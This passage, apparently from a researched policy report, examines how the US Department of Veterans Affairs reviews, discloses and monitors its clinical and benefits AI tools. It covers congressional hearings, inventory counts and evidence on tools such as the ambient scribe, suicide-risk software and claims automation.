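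The next level is the hospital's regional network. By September 2024, several networks had set up AI oversight subcommittees or were doing so, according to Worthington. Coverage was still incomplete a year later, since the 2025 strategy lists regional governance of high-impact health care AI as a future step. The strategy also lets hospitals use approved tools when headquarters cannot yet offer something similar, if they register their pilots centrally and report the outcomes.

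Central review began with the 2020 order. VA's consistency review used a set of questions to determine whether each use case was consistent with the principles. Any inconsistent use needed a plan to fix or retire it.

Worthington's 2024 compliance plan describes a longer process based on memorandum M-24-10. The sepsis model's owner would first submit a short form, which reviewers would use to decide whether the memorandum applied. They would then use a longer questionnaire to decide whether the model could affect safety or rights. Since it could, the owner would have to answer further questions and show that the model met the memorandum's requirements. Reviewers would also compare the model with how the hospital detects sepsis without AI. VA's AI Governance Council would make the final decision.

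If the model fell short, reviewers would first help its owner fix it. If that failed, VA could seek a one-year extension, issue a waiver or remove the model from use, after weighing the benefits and risks of removal. It could enforce a removal by denying the software permission to operate or blocking its connection to VA's network. VA had issued no waivers by September 2024.

Reviewers in the final step judged tools by the memorandum's requirements, not the six principles. The framework gave VA a common language, but whether a tool could stay depended on the budget office's rules, now those of M-25-21. The review process relied heavily on what owners disclosed, although VA was linking the process to purchasing and security approvals so that owners could not easily bypass it. Some reviewers came from the regional networks whose tools they would assess, so they would know local conditions well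 but might find it awkward to stop a colleague's project.

According to U.S. Medicine, VHA had 253 AI use cases in January 2026 and 68 percent of them were high-impact, which makes about 170 to review in depth. One VA official told the inspector general that the department took the 2025 federal guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That gives more responsibility to hospitals and regional networks, where VA's checks were least complete.

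### Model cards and monitoring

Once the sepsis model is ready for use, a model card would explain it to patients and staff. Alterovitz's 2024 slides make the cards part of informed consent. Clinicians reading a good card for the Epic model would have learned that it caught one case in three and that most of its alerts were false. Worthington's plan, five months later, lists model cards only among the planned features of VA's internal inventory, where they would mainly help developers understand and reuse each other's models. A card written for developers would probably be too technical for most patients.

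When VA asked some veterans what worried them about AI, 71 percent of the 75 who discussed its note-writing tool, the Ambient AI Scribe, had no fears. Those with concerns mostly raised privacy, which a model card could address by stating what the scribe records, where VA stores it and who can see it.

The framework's last principle requires regular monitoring after deployment. VA's existing system for reporting medical errors and near misses had no label for incidents involving AI. When the inspector general's staff searched it, they found no mention of AI, U.S. Medicine reported. The search could have missed errors caused by AI, because VA also had no way to identify records that staff had written with it. In a January 2026 review covered by MeriTalk, the inspector general found that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VA has since begun working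 with the Defense Health Agency on a way to tag AI-related incidents.

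## What Congress disputed and what the evidence shows

Alterovitz answered questions about VA's use of AI before two House subcommittees, on 29 January and 15 February 2024. He accompanied Charles Worthington, the department's chief AI officer, who gave the opening statements. Members of both parties wanted VA to use AI, but they disputed whether VA had to tell veterans about it, whether VA's reviewers could stop a bad use, and whether the tools were helping veterans.

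### Notice and consent

Matthew Rosendale, the Montana Republican who chaired the January hearing, asked whether VA tells veterans when it feeds their data into an AI model or when software has analyzed their case. VHA's privacy director, Stephania Griffin, confirmed that VA gives no specific notice, according to the hearing transcript, *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025). She explained that privacy law does not distinguish between technologies, so VA tells patients how it collects, uses and shares their data but not whether AI is involved.

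Alterovitz said that disclosure depended on the kind of use. Research volunteers sign consent forms. For other uses, his institute was piloting model cards, and VA's website had an inventory describing the AI tools in operation. Rosendale then said that VA still had no consistent process for having veterans sign a disclosure, and Alterovitz replied, "That is correct."

His three answers covered few patients, because most people in VA care are not research volunteers, the model cards were a trial, and the inventory helps only those who know to look for it. At the February hearing, transcribed in *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025), Worthington conceded that the inventory was "a pretty technical document" that VA would have to make understandable to patients. Rosendale asked when notice and consent would be in place. Worthington had no date, because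 VHA's ethics staff were still working out an approach. Rosendale called using AI in the meantime "dangerous" and "dishonest".

Rosendale treated notice and consent as a single demand, but consent is much harder to provide. If veterans could refuse to let software scan their records for suicide risk, the software would miss some of the people it is meant to find. Notice also has a drawback, which Rosendale himself raised. Veterans who know that software reads their clinical notes may tell their clinicians less. But secrecy only delays that until they find out some other way, and by then they may be angrier.

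By 2026 VA was asking for consent to at least one tool, the Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the clinical note. VA's *Transforming Care Through Conversation* says the scribe is always optional and records only with the veteran's verbal consent. Oliverio (2026), in *VA uses hundreds of AI systems*, describes a Navy veteran, Markus Williams, whose nurse asked whether he minded AI helping with the notes. He said no to the AI, and she "didn't seem too happy". Williams was able to refuse, though perhaps not entirely without pressure.

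A scribe is the easiest kind of AI to ask about because it records a conversation while the patient is in the room. Oliverio reports that veterans may still encounter other AI in their care or benefits without realizing it. Some clinicians use general chat tools to write notes, and VA could not tell every affected patient because it cannot identify which records staff wrote that way. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, John Bartrum, the under secretary for health, has promised guidance on clinical use of these tools that will include "transparency mechanisms". Its target date is April 2027, more than three years after Alterovitz agreed that a consistent process was missing.

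### Rejected and retired uses

Rosendale suspected that many of VA's AI committees were "talking shops", and in January he asked who made the final decision on a project. Worthington said VA was only beginning to govern AI as a separate category and had so far relied on its Data Governance Council. Alterovitz described local, regional and central layers of review, with oversight committees being tested at four medical centers. The layers would let VA match its scrutiny to the risk. Rosendale then asked whether anyone had ever rejected a use case, and Worthington could not say.

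He also asked Alterovitz how he knew "a bad AI use case" when he saw one. Alterovitz pointed to the consistency review. He later added that if a use does not pass, there is time to make a plan, ask more questions and analyze more data. That is a sensible way to improve a project, but he gave no example of a bad use case and did not say when VA would abandon one.

In February Rosendale reminded Worthington of the question about rejections, but ended by asking whether any *veterans* had refused AI. Worthington knew of no examples. No one at either hearing said whether VA itself had ever turned down a use of AI. The closest evidence came from Charles Rockefeller, cofounder of the health software company CuraPatient, who told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that VA's teams in Long Beach and Washington would let his product proceed only with the full approval of their oversight bodies.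 Those bodies could apparently refuse, but he did not mention a case in which they had.

VA also struggled to say how many AI use cases it had. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, complained in January that the department had listed 128 for the House and 300 for the Senate. Worthington called the inventory a work in progress.

Press reports use the number 227 for two different 2024 totals. The first is the number of AI use cases VA listed that year, as Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* explains. The White House budget office (OMB) added two from VA's inspector general, so some reports give 229. By coincidence, OMB's first tally of safety- or rights-impacting AI across all agencies was also 227, and 145 of those were VA's. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reports that 206 of the 227 in this government-wide tally received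 extensions of up to a year. The tally had risen to 351 by 23 January 2025, according to OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), so the first version may overstate VA's share.

VA's 2025 inventory has 367 entries. MeriTalk breaks them down into 138 deployed uses, 21 pilots, 136 in development or acquisition, and 72 that VA had retired. Air Force Times wrongly describes all 367 as operating. Without the retired entries, the total is 295. The number in active use had grown only from 130 to 138.

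The 72 retirements might include the rejections Rosendale was looking for. But VA's list does not give reasons, Air Force Times notes, so a tool retired because its contract lapsed or its pilot disappointed would look the same as one retired for breaching the principles. One retired tool, MARS, sorted trouble reports about VA's new electronic health record to find possible threats to patients. In 2024, VA expected sorting these reports by hand to become harder as more hospitals adopted the record, Nextgov/FCW reports, so the need for the tool had not clearly ended. VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said the department discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance, but did not say how often that had happened.

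The same gap affects the 215 uses that VA classes as high-impact. For those already deployed, the inventory has entries on most of the practices that M-25-21 requires. Slaven said VA monitors these tools continuously, but did not say how many meet every required practice or hold a waiver. The inventory predates the April 2026 compliance deadline, so it cannot show what effect the deadline had. FedScoop found that several agencies revised their inventories around that deadline. Some removed the high-impact label from certain uses, which ends the extra requirements but does not make the tools safer.

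Auditors have asked for better evidence. GAO (2025) told a House subcommittee in September that VA had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to update the AI inventory. GAO officials later told reporters that the central rule of oversight is "Show me, don't just tell me", and that agencies should set thresholds for correcting or retiring a system. Alterovitz's account of the consistency review included no such thresholds.

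The VA Office of Inspector General's findings support Rosendale more directly. The office found that VHA's program offices and field staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval from either Alterovitz's former institute or the chief AI officer's team. Consulting those teams was optional. New systems still needed security clearance to run on VA's network, as Worthington had stressed in 2024, but that clearance mainly covers security and privacy and does not establish that a diagnosis is right.

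VA's priorities had also shifted. In 2024 Worthington promised a "measured approach". In an April 2025 email that VA (2025) released, he interpreted the new federal memorandum as an instruction to "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". According to U.S. Medicine, VA leaders have since told Congress that VA has a policy to "aggressively deploy" AI. By the September 2025 hearing, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) listed Evan Carey as the institute's acting director.

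### Health results and false alarms

Self said at the January hearing that he was tired of hearing about theory and processes and wanted to know what veterans' health had gained. Alterovitz said his institute was involved in 15 to 20 projects, of which "maybe like three" were in use across the network. He said those three were producing significant results but did not name any, and added that some projects also aimed at efficiency or savings. He said an AI Tech Sprint, the institute's contest for outside developers, would produce something in 90 days.

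A system built in a 90-day contest is far from ready for routine care. CuraPatient won the first sprint in 2019, but in February 2024 Rockefeller still described its system as "soon to be mission ready". The company had spent more than two years on federal security certification and had completed five of six planned connections to VA's systems.

The evidence is better for tools that did not come from the institute. In written testimony in January, Worthington cited a study of GI Genius, which points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and said the tool halved the number that doctors miss. According to MeriTalk, VA has since reported that AI-assisted colonoscopy raised the odds of finding an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, by 21 percent, or about 4 percentage points. VA also links the use of STORM, which identifies patients at risk of overdose or suicide, to a 22 percent fall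 in mortality. Self wanted results of this kind, but finding more adenomas does not yet show that fewer patients get cancer, and the STORM figure may partly reflect other care that clinicians gave those patients.

In February Rosendale asked whether VA had information showing that AI could analyze any test more accurately than a doctor. Carolyn Clancy, a senior VHA official, said it did not. Her answer understated VA's evidence, since the department had testified about polyps two weeks earlier.

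Rosendale's most pointed question on safety was about software that searches clinical notes for signs of suicide risk. He asked how prone it was to false positives and what accuracy Alterovitz would accept, because he feared that a false alarm could make veterans lose personal freedoms, including gun ownership. Alterovitz gave neither number. He replied that a "human in the loop" always looks at the results, and that the software helps that person get through a large amount of text. Rosendale objected that a human had also written the notes, so the software was working from subjective material.

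Human review addresses part of the concern, since an alert alone should not trigger any action against a veteran, but the error rate still matters. Suppose one patient in 1,000 is in immediate danger and the software classifies 99 percent of patients correctly. It will probably flag that patient, along with about ten who are not in danger. A reviewer can clear those ten, though the review takes time and may distress them. But if the software misses the patient in danger, no reviewer will receive an alert about that patient.

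VA officials have continued to give the same answer, telling Nextgov/FCW that AI for veterans in crisis only supports clinicians' outreach and the training of crisis line staff. Meanwhile, the 2025 inventory includes a planned project to analyze crisis line calls for imminent suicide risk, and Rosendale's two questions will be just as relevant to it.

### The AI scribe

The institute's most visible success came from the Tech Sprint that began in 2023. It had one track for software that extracts information from paper records and another for scribes. Clancy told the February hearing that VA would test the scribes in its simulation center in Orlando. She said staff who had already tried one company's product were "wildly excited". VA selected two companies, Abridge and Knowtex, and then had to settle what Clancy called sensitive policy issues about informed consent, according to Fierce Healthcare's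 *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*.

The pilot began at ten medical centers in October 2025, about two years after the contest, ExecutiveBiz reports. VA then moved fast. A company manager said in a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, that Abridge's scribe was on track to reach 400,000 recorded visits by late June 2026. In September VA announced a gradual expansion (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). Abridge then won a place on an enterprise contract worth $775.7 million (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*).

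The published results are encouraging but limited. eVisit, a telehealth company, reported in its blog post *What We Heard at IDGA’s Veterans Healthcare Summit* that clinicians saved between 15 minutes and two hours a day and that veterans' satisfaction at the pilot sites rose from 92 to 95 percent. Satisfaction had little room to improve, and without a comparison to similar clinics that had no scribe, it is hard to say what caused the increase. A doctor who leads the work in VA's network for California, Nevada and Hawaii told Becker's Hospital Review that acceptance among veterans was "almost universal".

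None of these figures measures whether the notes are accurate. A national VA team audits a sample of them, and Abridge's manager said his product always ranked first, but that would mean only that the other products did worse. For a purchase of this size, VA should publish the error rates, including how many errors clinicians catch before they sign the notes.

### Chat tools in clinical care

The general chat tools that clinicians also used for notes lacked the scribe's safeguards. MeriTalk reports that more than 95,000 people had signed up for one of them, VA GPT, by early 2026, and users said it saved them two to three hours a week. Nobody knows how much of this use is clinical. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classified 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing notes.

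In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of a potential risk to patient safety. Pete Kasperowicz, then VA's press secretary, replied that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. Alterovitz had given the same answer about the suicide software, but it is weaker here because a clinician who relies on a summary may not know what the software left out.

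The full review in June cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation. About 1.5 percent of the output was invented, and 44 percent of those inventions were serious, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The software also omitted 3.5 percent of the relevant sentences, and 17 percent of those omissions were serious. The study did not test VA's tools, whose error rates may differ. The inspector general's staff rejected VA leaders' comparison with search engines, because a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

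VA's AI leaders had introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety. The center's AI lead recalled a single meeting with VHA's Digital Health Office. After the January warning, VA gave the center a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee.

Bartrum accepted the recommendations on safeguards and on tracking AI risks, but agreed only in principle to define which clinical uses are allowed. His plan includes testing before use, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse, all by April 2027. It does not commit VA to classifying the tools as high-impact, and clinicians can keep using them for most of another year before the new rules are due.

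### Benefit claims

Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick of Florida, the senior Democrat at the January hearing, asked about software that helps process disability claims. Her staff had visited a site that used it and heard mixed opinions from employees about whether it was useful. She asked how VA collected their feedback, how it checked that the software worked and how often the output fell short. Worthington was not familiar with the program. He said in general terms that VA compares a model's output with what it should produce, and he offered to find out the rest. Alterovitz did not respond to the question, which concerned a part of VA outside the health service where he worked.

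VA has since published figures for one claims tool, TERA Memorandum Automation, which fills in answers on forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. The department reports that the tool is 98.12 percent accurate and has helped with more than 181,000 forms, saving about 54,600 hours, according to Air Force Times. That is roughly 18 minutes a form. If the accuracy figure applies to whole forms, about 3,400 contained an error, but the number could be higher if it applies to single answers.

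A form that leaves out a real exposure could cause a veteran to lose benefits, and one that adds a false exposure could lead VA to pay a claim it should have denied. Claims processors are supposed to check the answers, but they may become less careful with a tool that is nearly always right. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars wants people to review the output of such tools and VA to retest their accuracy after a month, six months and a year.
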